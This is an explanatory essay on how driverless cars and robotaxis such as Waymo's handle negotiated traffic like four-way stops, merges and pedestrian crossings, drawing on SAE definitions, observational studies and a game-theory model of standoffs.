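# Driverless cars in negotiated traffic, and what their limits mean for people who must keep driving

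## What a driverless car is and where it may drive

A driverless car and a car with a human driver pull up to a four-way stop at almost the same moment. The human driver waits for the other car to go. When it doesn't, she starts to roll forward, but the driverless car has just begun to move too, so both brake and wait again. Nobody is in danger or has broken a rule. If both cars had human drivers, a nod or a wave would probably have settled who went first.

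An automated driving system drives a driverless car, and nobody inside has the job of taking over. The system is hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within set conditions, while it is on. A driverless car that carries paying passengers is a robotaxi. Waymo, which has the largest American robotaxi fleet, reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Its cars are less dependable in negotiated traffic, where road users must settle between themselves who goes first because the rules are missing, ambiguous or suspended. "Self-driving" can mean several different things. Until its meaning is clear, we can't clearly explain why negotiated traffic is hard for a machine that can track dozens of moving objects at once, or what that means for people who drive, including older people who might be glad to stop.

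### The levels of driving automation

Engineers and regulators take most of their vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers. Its definition of the driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning maneuvers, and making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals and gestures. It excludes choosing a destination and a departure time. Under this definition, communicating with other road users is part of driving, so a system that does the whole task must do it too.

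The levels then sort systems by how much of the task they do and what remains for a person.

| SAE level | What the system does while it is on | What the person in the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects the system |
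| 3, conditional | Does the whole driving task in limited conditions | May stop watching, but must take over on request |
| 4, high | Does the whole task in limited conditions, and brings the car to a safe stop if it cannot continue | Rides as a passenger |
| 5, full | Does the whole task wherever a typical skilled driver could | Rides as a passenger |

SAE International stresses that an automation level describes the feature in use, not the car. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control on a country road and a Level 3 feature for freeway traffic jams, and the driver's duties change with the feature in use.

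A buyer can tell from a feature's level whether she is a driver or a passenger, but not how skilled the feature is. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International concedes that outsiders could not determine it with any set of tests. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 feature for open roads, with other traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build.

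### Three things people call self-driving

SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for vehicles with no driver present, vehicles that no user is driving, and vehicles in which a system does any part of the driving. In practice, the term covers three products, and the person inside has a very different role in each.

A Level 2 car steers, brakes and accelerates, often for long stretches without error. But it recognizes only some of the objects and events that matter, so a human driver must keep watching and notice the rest. Tesla has sold a well-known example under the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" since 2024.

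A Level 3 car may ask for a takeover, which is when a human resumes driving from the automated system. The person may look away from the road but has to stay able to respond. After the alert, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. In SAE International's example of a freeway crash, the feature can handle the traffic jam but not the wreck or the emergency workers rerouting traffic around it, so the person drives that part. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 feature, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022. Level 2 and Level 3 cars are both partly automated, since both depend on a human driver.

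A driverless car, at Level 4, has no such dependence while it stays inside its operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which it is designed and allowed to drive. If a component fails, or the car is about to leave its domain, the system itself must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. The car may park on the shoulder or stop in the lane, and a passenger can sleep throughout.

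*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, separates the last two cases by why a person might have to drive. In one, she must respond to a prompt because ignoring it is dangerous. In the other, she needs to respond only if she wants to reach her destination; if she ignores the prompt, she ends up parked short of it.

None of these products is fully autonomous. Full autonomy, or Level 5, means driving without human help anywhere and in any conditions a human driver could manage. A Level 5 car could still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm, but its design could not restrict it by weather, hour or place within its region of the world. Below Level 5, operating domains can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. City robotaxis have far larger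 domains, but these are still limited and can shrink. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a California order that removed freeways from Waymo's domain in November 2026.

A robotaxi service area can be smaller than the area where the technology would work. A company may leave out a district because it expects too little revenue there or wants to limit its risk, as SAE International notes. A map of the service shows where the company has chosen to operate and has permission to do so. The map is only weak evidence that the cars could not drive elsewhere, and it gives no reason to think they could.

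### From sensing to steering

Most automated driving systems grew out of a sequence of separate steps, and the four-way stop is a convenient place to follow it.

A driverless car first senses its surroundings. Cameras pick up color and fine detail, such as the state of a traffic light. Radar measures distance and speed and works well in fog. Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional picture from their reflections. Waymo uses all three, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Software combines the readings and locates the car, often by matching them to a detailed map. It also reduces the scene to a list of objects with positions and speeds. At the intersection, the list might contain a sedan standing at the opposite line and a cyclist approaching from the right.

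Prediction is the part of the software that estimates what other road users will do next. For each road user, it usually lists several possible actions over the next few seconds and assigns each a probability. In an invented example, it might assign the sedan a 60 percent chance of staying put, a 30 percent chance of driving straight ahead and a 10 percent chance of turning left across the driverless car's path.

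The planner chooses the car's own path and speed. Planners commonly generate many candidate paths and score each one for collision risk, compliance with traffic law, progress and comfort. If there is a 10 percent chance that the sedan will turn across the intersection, driving straight through at normal speed scores badly. Holding still scores well on safety but poorly on progress, and creeping forward falls somewhere between. A controller then converts the chosen path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. The whole cycle repeats many times a second, so the system decides again whether to wait with each new set of estimates, and a car can stand at a line for a long time without any malfunction.

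Dividing the work into steps often lets engineers find the step that failed when something goes wrong. But each handover also loses information. If the sensing step passes on "pedestrian, standing" and drops the turned head or the raised palm, the later steps cannot recover it. Engineers can add categories for such gestures, but only for the ones they have thought of.

Newer systems learn the steps together. Engineers train one large neural network, or several connected ones, on recorded driving to turn sensor data into a path for the car. Training adjusts every part to improve the final path, so a cue such as a hesitant roll of another vehicle's wheels can influence the path even if nobody has named it. Tesla and the British company Wayve have built systems this way. In these systems, though, a bad choice is harder to trace to its cause. The network also depends on what the recordings contain,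 and very few show a police officer waving cars through a red light. Many designs are compromises in which engineers train the parts together but keep intermediate outputs they can inspect and a separate check that can reject a dangerous path.

### What remote assistance does and does not do

When a driverless car encounters a situation its software cannot resolve, it can contact remote staff, who give it information or suggest a path, usually without steering it. This is called remote assistance. SAE International gives two examples. In one, a car encounters unannounced road construction, and the assistant draws a new path around it. In the other, a car has stopped for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed.

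In both cases the software still does all of the driving, including monitoring the road and braking. In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, and SAE International does not count this as automation. If a feature needs a distant person to take over and bring the car to safety, even occasionally, it belongs at Level 3.

Remote assistance therefore offers little protection against a sudden hazard. A remote assistant must see and understand the scene over a data connection before replying, and there is no time for that when a child runs into the street. Assistants are more useful when a car has already stopped and cannot determine how to continue. The delay still matters then, because by the time an assistant has looked at a four-way stop, the driver opposite may have driven on or started to wave.

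Under the definitions, a ride with remote assistance correctly counts as driverless, so the industry's totals for driverless rides can include rides in which a person helped the software.

### Where driverless cars carry passengers in December 2026

Several companies now carry passengers with no driver in the car. By the end of 2025, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide were doing so in Chinese cities including Wuhan, Beijing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and WeRide had also begun driverless service in Abu Dhabi. In the United States, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox began offering the public free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025, and Tesla began giving some rides in Austin without an employee on board in January 2026.

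Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates on a much larger scale than its American rivals. It carries passengers only in the United States and is still "laying the groundwork" for service in other countries, such as Spain and Canada.

Waymo had fifteen service areas by late October 2026, counted from the company's announcements because press counts differ. In February, Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) put the total at ten metropolitan areas. TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) lists them: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Waymo began taking riders in Nashville in April. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported that Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed at the start of September. The fifteenth is Las Vegas, where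 Waymo was still admitting riders in stages in late October, to a service area of 24 square miles.

The staged openings may explain some of the disagreement. Waymo (2026) reports that nearly 150,000 people from an interest list rode in Dallas between February and August, before the company opened the service to everyone. A count that leaves out cities at that early stage will be lower. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave a total of 13 in mid-November and attributed it to the company.

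The official figure for Waymo's fleet comes from two safety recalls the company filed in November 2026. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently every car it runs (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo does not publish a breakdown by city, but Bloomberg has estimated one. Its estimates, relayed in September by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, about 100 in Dallas and about 50 in Orlando. On these figures, more than half of the fleet works in three metropolitan areas, and a new city may have only a few dozen cars.

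Waymo said it gave 500,000 paid rides a week when it served ten areas, ten times the figure for May 2024. Trip reports collected by the California Public Utilities Commission allow a partial check. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Its cars carried no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove there, so the fleet's total mileage is a poor measure of how much human driving it replaces.

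The service areas remain small. Bloomberg's estimates for twelve of them total roughly 1,500 square miles, and Waymo announced nearly 250 more at the end of October. Together they cover about 0.05 percent of US land. The share of people who live or work inside them is far higher because Waymo chose dense cities. Drivers in small towns, or on the roads between these cities, still can't use a robotaxi.

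## How road users settle who goes first

Waymo's cars operate in dense cities, where many people cross their paths. When traffic law does not determine who goes first, the encounter becomes negotiated traffic.

### What counts as a negotiation

Negotiation starts when either road user could safely go first as long as the other waits. What each should do depends on what the other is about to do, which neither knows yet. Following rules and avoiding collisions can look similar from outside. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty street is following a rule, and her decision doesn't depend on anyone else's behavior. A driver who brakes because a car has swerved into her lane is avoiding a collision and needs no agreement from the other driver.

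In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) define a "space-sharing conflict" as a situation from which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. This is broader than the "traffic conflict" of older safety research, in which people will collide if nobody changes course. Two cars standing at a four-way stop are not on a collision course, but they are in a space-sharing conflict because both drivers want to use the middle of the intersection. They define an interaction as a situation in which a space-sharing conflict appears to influence the behavior of at least two of the road users involved.

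Adjustment by one road user is therefore not enough for an interaction. If a pedestrian waits at the curb while a driver passes at a steady speed without noticing her, only she has adapted, so the two have not interacted. If the driver notices her and keeps his eyes ahead to show that he won't yield, Markkula and colleagues would allow that to count as an interaction, although a bystander might not be able to tell the two cases apart. They accept this uncertainty because road users also have to act on what they can see and guess.

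An interaction counts as negotiated traffic only if the rules also fail to settle who goes first. At a zebra crossing, a driver slows, and a pedestrian sees this and steps out. They have adjusted to each other, but both already knew who had priority. When a power cut turns off the traffic lights at a busy intersection, many drivers no longer know which rule applies and have to work out an order as they go.

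### Four ordinary places

At an American four-way stop, the driver who stops first goes first, and if two stop together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. That covers most arrivals, but two drivers can disagree by half a second about who stopped first, and if four cars stop together, every driver has someone on the right and must wait. Drivers also depart from the rule when it is clear who should go first. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of social research carried out alongside the engineers of a driverless car, describes a habit the researchers named "piggybacking," in which a driver crosses out of turn under cover of another car. The researchers count their analysis of this habit among their successes in influencing the car's design, so engineers can use at least some unwritten customs once somebody has described them.

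In a zipper merge, two lanes become one and drivers from each lane take turns. The convention doesn't settle who goes first, and each driver still has to find out whether the driver alongside intends to follow it. One driver slows a little, which opens a gap, and the other may or may not move toward it. If traffic is so light that nobody has to change speed, drivers merge without interacting, even though the lanes and signs are the same.

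On a narrow street with parked cars, who goes first can depend entirely on negotiation. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* deals with a road that narrows from both sides, where no rule gives either oncoming driver the right of way, so they must negotiate. Where parked cars block only one side, many countries give priority to the driver whose lane is clear, but a single van parked on the other side can remove that priority and leave the drivers to negotiate.

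The pedestrian at an unmarked crossing is the hardest to classify. In much of the United States, drivers must yield to her at a corner even without painted lines, while in the middle of a block she must yield to them. Many people don't know this or don't trust others to follow it. If she waits and the driver never adjusts, there is no interaction, but there is one if she puts a foot on the road and the driver slows down. That interaction is a negotiation if each is watching the other instead of relying on the law.

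None of these places inherently involves negotiation, but a badly parked van or a second car at the line can create it on almost any street. A company therefore cannot map an operating domain that excludes negotiation, even though it can keep its cars off freeways or out of snow.

### Movement and gestures

People negotiate partly by how they move and partly by signals they make for the purpose. Markkula and colleagues define implicit communication as behavior that affects a road user's own movement or perception and that others can also read as a signal or a request. For example, slowing early changes the car's speed, and a pedestrian can see from it that the driver will probably yield. Explicit communication signals or requests something without affecting the sender's own movement or perception. Examples include waves, nods, turn signals, horns and flashed headlights. A glance at another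 driver is usually implicit, because turning one's head also changes what one sees.

The definition of implicit communication does not depend on intention. A pedestrian who walks briskly toward the curb reveals her plan whether she wants to or not.

Road users can communicate a fair amount through movement. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), by Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, lists five elements: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Brown argues that road users combine these to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. Position may be the least obvious element. *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer's review of fifteen recent studies, describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues that linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator. Drivers moved sideways toward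 pedestrians when yielding and away from them when not yielding.

Many explicit signals have several meanings. Markkula and colleagues' list of behaviors observed in earlier research includes drivers flashing their headlights to let someone else go first, to announce that they are going first themselves, and to tell a slower driver ahead to speed up or move over. A raised hand can be a request to stop or a thank-you. A driver who waves someone on is also promising to wait, but a police officer directing traffic on foot is not. People usually work out the meaning from the setting and from what has just happened.

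### How often people signal openly

The best-known evidence suggests that drivers do not settle most encounters with waves and nods. If they did, a car that could not read these signals would be in constant difficulty. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) observed pedestrians and approaching vehicles at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich. At each site, one observer followed the pedestrian and another the driver, and together they used a checklist of 99 possible events to record what each did. Of 989 observations, 701 were interactions.

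In the 701 cases, nobody honked and two drivers flashed their lights. Observers could record the driver's hands in 475 cases, and the driver gestured in 19 of them (4 percent). About 6 percent of pedestrians used a hand gesture, while 89 percent looked toward the approaching vehicle, and most slowed or stopped before crossing. The team questioned 144 pedestrians just after they had crossed. Those in Leeds and Athens said they relied much more on the vehicle, above all its speed and distance, than on anything the driver did. The Munich group showed no clear difference, but it had only 14 people.

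Lee and colleagues conclude that driverless cars may have little need for explicit signals on city streets of this kind. This is serious evidence against the idea that traffic depends on gestures, but it has limits. The speed limit was generally 50 kilometers an hour (about 30 miles an hour), and they expect more explicit communication on slower streets, at short distances and in deadlocks. They avoided rush hours because crowds made it too hard to follow two people at once. The low figures also exclude eye contact, which they dropped from the checklist after trials showed that observers could not identify it with certainty. Every site also had a priority rule, which favored pedestrians at a zebra crossing in Munich and drivers at the other five sites.

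*Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) examined gestures in recordings of people's ordinary trips, focusing on moments when drivers yielded to pedestrians. Gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. Drivers used them to settle the right of way efficiently, while pedestrians used them to say thank you. The sample contains only encounters in which the driver yielded, so it suggests when people gesture but gives little indication of how common gestures are in traffic as a whole.

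The European and American findings can both be true if gestures are rare overall but concentrated in ambiguous encounters. Suppose that 50 of a hypothetical 1,000 encounters are ambiguous, and that people gesture in half of those and in 2 percent of the rest. That makes 25 gestures in the ambiguous encounters and 19 in the others, or 44 in all. People would then gesture in only about 4 percent of encounters, but more than half of the gestures would occur in the 5 percent that are ambiguous.

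According to Lee and Domeyer, road users rely mainly on movement at first, and explicit signals become more frequent as they get closer. Pipkorn and colleagues analyzed American recordings and found that drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60 percent of encounters, usually near the start. Exchanges while moving were least common at zebra crossings and stop signs, where the road layout had already partly settled who should go first.

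### What a car misses if it reads only movement

A driverless car that perfectly tracked every position and speed, but nothing else, would interpret most encounters well. It could detect a cyclist slowing down or a pedestrian leaning forward and stepping off the curb. Its inability to recognize gestures would hardly affect its average performance in typical traffic. It would do worse mostly in ambiguous encounters, where both parties may have stopped and a gesture is the only new information. A person who stands still and waves a car on has almost the same position and speed as one who is only standing still.

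Gesture recognition would help, and researchers have built software that distinguishes "stop," "go" and "thank you" fairly well in tests. But labelling a gesture may not be enough. Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, describe pedestrians' gestures as subtle, ambiguous and dependent on context. If pedestrians most often raise a hand to say thanks, as the Boston findings suggest, a car that treats every raised hand as a request to stop will brake for people who are thanking it.

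Road users also need context to interpret a movement. A car that edges toward the lane line may be about to move over, or its driver may be making room for a motorcycle. In a study that Lee and Domeyer summarize, Felbel and colleagues asked drivers on German motorways to describe lane changes aloud. Of the cues the drivers mentioned, 42 percent were movements, 13 percent were explicit signals such as turn indicators, and 45 percent concerned the situation, including the spacing between vehicles.

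Driverless cars also have difficulty sending signals to other road users. Markkula and colleagues point out that people can see where a human driver is looking, but a driverless car's sensors do not visibly turn toward what they detect. A pedestrian must judge from the car's movement whether it has detected her, unless it has some other way to signal this.

### The family at the curb

In the most detailed study of driverless cars in these situations, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analyzed 18 hours of footage from 70 videos that other people had posted on YouTube. They presented the results at a leading conference on human–computer interaction in 2023 and won a best paper award. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they studied particular sequences closely instead of doing a broader, shallower survey. For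 the encounters they studied, they traced who did what, in which order, and how the others responded.

In one video, a family of four stood at the curb of a residential street in the United States, waiting to cross where there was no marked crossing. A driverless car approached and slowed. The two adults waved it on, but it stopped right beside them and stayed there for 11 seconds. The family started to cross, and the car began to move again. They jumped back onto the sidewalk, and the person in the back seat rolled down the window and called, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

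The car appeared to offer the family the road by slowing, but the adults waved it on. When the car stopped, it seemed to refuse their offer and repeat its own. The family eventually accepted and started to cross, but the car then moved forward. Most human drivers would have driven on after the wave or waited until the family was across. The video cannot show what the software calculated. The software may have missed the wave, or detected it and given it too little weight.

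According to the University of Copenhagen, the cars had particular trouble with yielding. They did not consistently recognize when they should stop for somebody, or when somebody was stopping for them. Failing to yield can frighten or hurt someone, while failing to recognize another driver's offer to yield keeps that driver and the people behind waiting. Brown adds that the cars most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping in the road. Some of these situations were fairly common, such as a driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop or a traffic cone slightly out of place.

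These findings show that such failures happened and how they unfolded, but not how often they occurred. Enthusiasts chose the rides, routes and clips, and a strange encounter makes a better video than an uneventful trip. They could also have left out failures, since people who like a technology may prefer to show it working. The sample mixes two kinds of vehicle, which Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* identifies as Waymo and Tesla cars. The Teslas of that period were only partly automated.

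The footage is also old. *The halting problem* (Brown, 2021), a talk given in September 2021, already described the project's Tesla and Waymo videos, so some of the clips may show software from five years ago. The study is therefore out of date as evidence of what a Waymo car does today. Its account of what other road users expect is less dated, because people's driving habits have changed far more slowly than the software.

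### Later observations on the street

Researchers in Stockholm and Linköping have since filmed traffic themselves. In March 2026, Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* described how Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University rode automated shuttle buses over a long period and filmed their encounters from several angles. Brown filmed automated driving systems already in use in the United States. The researchers then searched the recordings for moments when an encounter went wrong and annotated what each party did.

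According to Brown, driverless cars still have trouble at four-way stops. They stop and take a very long time to decide whether to go. When one starts, it sometimes moves at the same moment as another car and then stops again. People at these intersections act quickly on small cues, such as a car rolling forward slightly. By the time the driverless car recognizes a gap as an invitation, the person who offered it may have given up and started to move.

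This is better evidence than enthusiasts' videos, because the researchers chose what to film. But it does not show how often the cars fail, because the researchers were looking for failures and Stockholm University does not report how many junctions the cars passed through without trouble. It also does not name the systems at fault or date the recordings. Findings from shuttle buses may not carry over to a robotaxi with newer software, though both face the same impatient public.

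Many encounters with driverless cars are probably unremarkable. *It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) studied how U.S. residents perceive the driverless cars they meet on public roads, and its title suggests that at least some find nothing special about them. Human drivers also misread one another. Markkula and colleagues cite research that found one driver's mistaken belief that another would yield was a key factor in fatal intersection crashes. The fieldwork therefore supports only the conclusion that driverless cars were still having recognizable trouble with timing at some junctions, and nobody has published how often this happened.

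### Why a stopped car is not neutral

Engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice when a car is uncertain, and in many emergencies it is. Drivers also regularly pause to yield, so when a car stops at a line or short of a narrow gap during a negotiation, other people take it as an offer to let them go first. Brown compares this to conversation, where a speaker may pause on purpose to get a listener's attention, and an unexplained silence makes the listener wonder what is wrong.

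A driverless car may instead stop because its planning software finds no available action safe enough, a problem called freezing. From outside, this looks the same as yielding. If the driver opposite takes it as an offer to go first just as the software registers the way as clear, both cars move and both brake. If she waits to see what the car is doing, her pause may cause the software to keep the car stopped. Brown found such standoffs in the early videos.

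Pelikan writes that human interaction has no "time-out mode," so people go on interpreting a car after it has stopped. She argues that an automated vehicle should recognize when someone makes room for it and accelerate quickly enough to use that room. Human drivers often slow down without stopping. At the Munich zebra crossing, Lee and colleagues found that 73 percent of vehicles slowed for the observed pedestrian but only 55 percent stopped. A well-timed slowdown can let both the driver and the pedestrian keep moving, and the pedestrian learns sooner what to expect.

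Other road users might make allowances if they knew that no human was driving, but often they don't seem to notice. Lee and Domeyer describe an experiment in which Berge and colleagues hid the driver so that a car appeared to be empty. Only 30 percent of cyclists noticed without prompting that nobody seemed to be at the wheel, compared with 98 percent when prompted. Waymo's bulky roof sensors are easier to spot, and many San Franciscans know them well. Elsewhere, people may interpret a robotaxi's hesitation as they would any driver's.

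Carmakers could put a display on the outside of the car to explain a stop. In a virtual-reality experiment by Lau and colleagues, people began crossing earliest and reported the most trust when a display showed that the car was yielding. But when the car did not yield despite this display, 3 of 31 participants crossed unsafely. Nobody did so when the car had no display, or one that showed only that it was driving itself. International guidance therefore recommends that a display never contradict the car's motion. It also recommends that a display never advise people what to do, since no car can account for everything around it. For example, if a truck is coming in the next lane, "I am stopping" is a safer message than "cross now".

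Movement signals also have limits. In a driving simulator study by Mohammad and colleagues, automated vehicles braked briefly to show their intentions. This did not change how quickly drivers responded or which gaps they accepted, perhaps because the drivers could not perceive the braking.

### Customs differ from place to place

A car that had learned to negotiate well in one city would still have to adjust in another. Lee and colleagues observed one intersection in each of three cities, all without traffic lights for the pedestrians they watched. Their observations give an idea of how much behavior can vary.

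| Observed behavior | Leeds | Athens | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian did not stop before crossing | 39% | 38% | 3% |
| Pedestrian kept the same pace while crossing | 41% | 84% | 21% |
| Vehicle slowed for the pedestrian | 30% | 17% | 21% |
| Vehicle stopped for the pedestrian | 7% | 9% | 21% |

Prediction software trained at the Munich intersection to predict that pedestrians will stop first would be wrong more than a third of the time in Leeds or Athens. If the software were trained in Athens instead, it would predict that people in Munich were about to step out when they were about to wait, and the car would slow unnecessarily. Custom may not explain the whole difference. Most of the Leeds pedestrians were young adults near a university, while most of those in Athens were middle-aged and in the city center. The roads also differed, and Lee and colleagues advise caution in comparing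 the cities.

Germany offers a clearer case of a custom growing up around a written rule. At an intersection without signs or lights, German law gives priority to whoever comes from the right. Zhang and Theisen, whose study Lee and Domeyer summarize, used recordings of ordinary traffic to see whether drivers and cyclists followed this rule. Cyclists were more likely than drivers to disregard it. Both were more likely to give up their priority when they were turning right, when they had arrived later, or when the other road user was already close to the middle of the road. A driverless car that always insisted on its priority would be within the law but would sometimes surprise people who expected it to give way. If it always gave way, a driver on its left who had stopped, as the law requires, would wonder why it didn't go.

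## Planning when each driver's choice depends on the other's

A driverless car that has priority over a driver on its left should go only if its software predicts that she will wait. She may be watching the car to see whether it will go. Her next move depends partly on the car's, which the software has not yet selected.

### Why predicting first and planning second can fail

In the traditional approach, a driverless car first predicts how other road users will move, then plans its own movements, treating those predictions as fixed. But a driver in the next lane may slow down because the driverless car has moved toward her.

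According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study of robots moving among people before 2010 used this design. That year, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause explained in *Unfreezing the Robot* why it fails. They wrote about a small robot in a crowd of pedestrians, but their argument also applies to a car trying to merge into slow, dense traffic.

Suppose the software predicts the position of each car in the target lane separately. It can't predict their speeds exactly, so each prediction covers a stretch of road that gets longer the further ahead in time it goes. In predictions several seconds ahead, the stretches overlap and fill the lane. The planner has to avoid all of them and finds no path that is safe enough, so the car freezes.

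Even a perfect prediction of where every car would be if the driverless car stayed out of the lane would not always let it enter. Suppose those cars keep 8 meters apart. The driverless car is 5 meters long and needs 3 meters clear at each end, or 11 meters in all. No gap is long enough, so the planner still stops the car.

Human drivers merge into traffic like this every day because they can create the gap they need. A driver edges toward the lane line, and the driver behind responds by dropping back 3 meters. A planner that treats the other cars' paths as fixed cannot find that space, however accurate its predictions are. Trautman and Krause state in their abstract, which fish60 (2010) posted in *Lab Meeting November 15, 2010*, that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty has much to do with freezing.

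Their solution was to predict the people and the robot together, so that each path the robot might take comes with the reactions it would probably cause. In 2013, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in 488 runs with a real robot in dense crowds. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as theirs, according to *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. At nearly one pedestrian per square meter, their planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. This is good evidence that accounting for cooperation helps, but it is weaker evidence about cars, since a slow robot that misjudges a pedestrian's cooperation does far less harm than a car that misjudges a driver's.

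A predict-then-plan car keeps replanning, so it can respond as soon as another driver slows to make room. This gets it through most traffic, where gaps are plentiful or another driver acts first. But the car responds only to cooperation that has already begun, so if the other driver is waiting for a sign from the car, both keep waiting.

### A game of chicken at the four-way stop

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the game of chicken, each player does best by going while the other gives way, and both do worst if both go. Two drivers who reach a four-way stop together are in roughly this position.

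The costs below are invented and measured in seconds. The 1,000 seconds stand for the harm of a collision.

| | She goes | She yields |
|---|---|---|
| **You go** | 1,000 each | You lose 0, she loses 3 |
| **You yield** | You lose 3, she loses 0 | 5 each |

Let *p* be the probability that she goes. If you go, you lose 1,000*p* seconds on average. If you yield, you lose 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 5 − 2*p*. The better choice is the one with the smaller average loss.

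Nothing distinguishes the two drivers, so it is natural to look for a strategy that both could use. In a symmetric mixed equilibrium, both go with the same probability, and neither can reduce her average loss by changing her own behavior. That requires going and yielding to cost the same:

1,000*p* = 5 − 2*p*, so *p* = 5 ÷ 1,002, or about 0.005.

Each driver therefore goes about 0.5 percent of the time. Both wait in about 99 percent of meetings (0.995 × 0.995), one goes and the other yields in about 1 percent, and both go about once in 40,000 meetings. Each driver loses almost 5 seconds on average. If they had tossed a coin to decide who went first, each would have lost an average of 1.5 seconds. The drivers go even less often when a collision counts as a larger loss. At 100,000 seconds, each goes about once in 20,000 meetings.

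The game has two other equilibria, one where you go and she yields and one where she goes and you yield. Both drivers prefer either of these to waiting together, since even the driver who yields loses 3 seconds instead of 5, but they have difficulty agreeing on who should yield.

A small forward movement can settle this. Suppose you roll forward half a meter and she now thinks there is a 20 percent chance that you will go. Her average penalty would be 200 seconds for going and 4.6 seconds for yielding (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5). She stays where she is, you see that, and you drive on. She would have yielded if she had put the chance at anything above about 0.5 percent, which is why such a small movement can be enough. If both of you roll forward at once, though, the tie returns. And if drivers have learned that a certain kind of car creeps forward but always brakes when anyone else moves, they can't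 infer anything from its creeping.

Now suppose everyone knows that the driverless car will always yield, so *p* is zero. The other driver loses nothing by going and 5 seconds by yielding, so she goes, and so does everyone after her. If ten drivers arrive one after another, the car waits half a minute. Drivers all give way to a car that they know never yields.

Real drivers don't do these calculations. They can also brake after they have started, and they want to be polite to the people they meet. The model is still useful for its qualitative predictions. Two cautious drivers can end up in a standoff, and a driver who is predictably cautious makes the other more likely to go.

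### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball applied the same reasoning to pedestrians in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). People hesitate to step in front of a human driver partly because the driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. A driverless car that reliably stops removes that fear. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to cross with impunity, which could make city neighborhoods better for walking but would slow driverless cars so much that fewer people might want them.

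His argument assumes that pedestrians can recognize a driverless car and trust it to stop, and that they hold back mainly out of fear. If courtesy, habit or the law also restrains them, the effect will be smaller.

*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar prediction with 50 licensed drivers from New York City, using a virtual-reality simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant met automated cars at intersections with yield signs on both approaches. One type of car always tried to yield, one never did, and the third used a neural network trained on earlier encounters between human drivers. Each participant met each type four times, and all the cars looked the same. The software matched the automated car's speed to the participant's on the approach so that both would arrive at the same time.

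Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues analyzed the recordings in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026). The totals below are sums of their counts across the intersections.

| Behavior of the automated car | Meetings | Human driver went first |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 199 | 151 (76%) |
| Trained on human drivers | 200 | 116 (58%) |
| Never yields | 195 | 10 (5%) |

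People went first more often when the car was set to yield, as the game predicts. But the always-yielding car still went first in 48 meetings, nearly a quarter. It approached at a slow, constant speed, and participants had no way to know that it was set to yield. Yang and colleagues found that participants hesitated more with this car than with either of the others. "I just waited there until they eventually went," one participant said. Another compared it to meeting Waymo cars on hilly streets in San Francisco, where both would stop and wait for up to 30 seconds.

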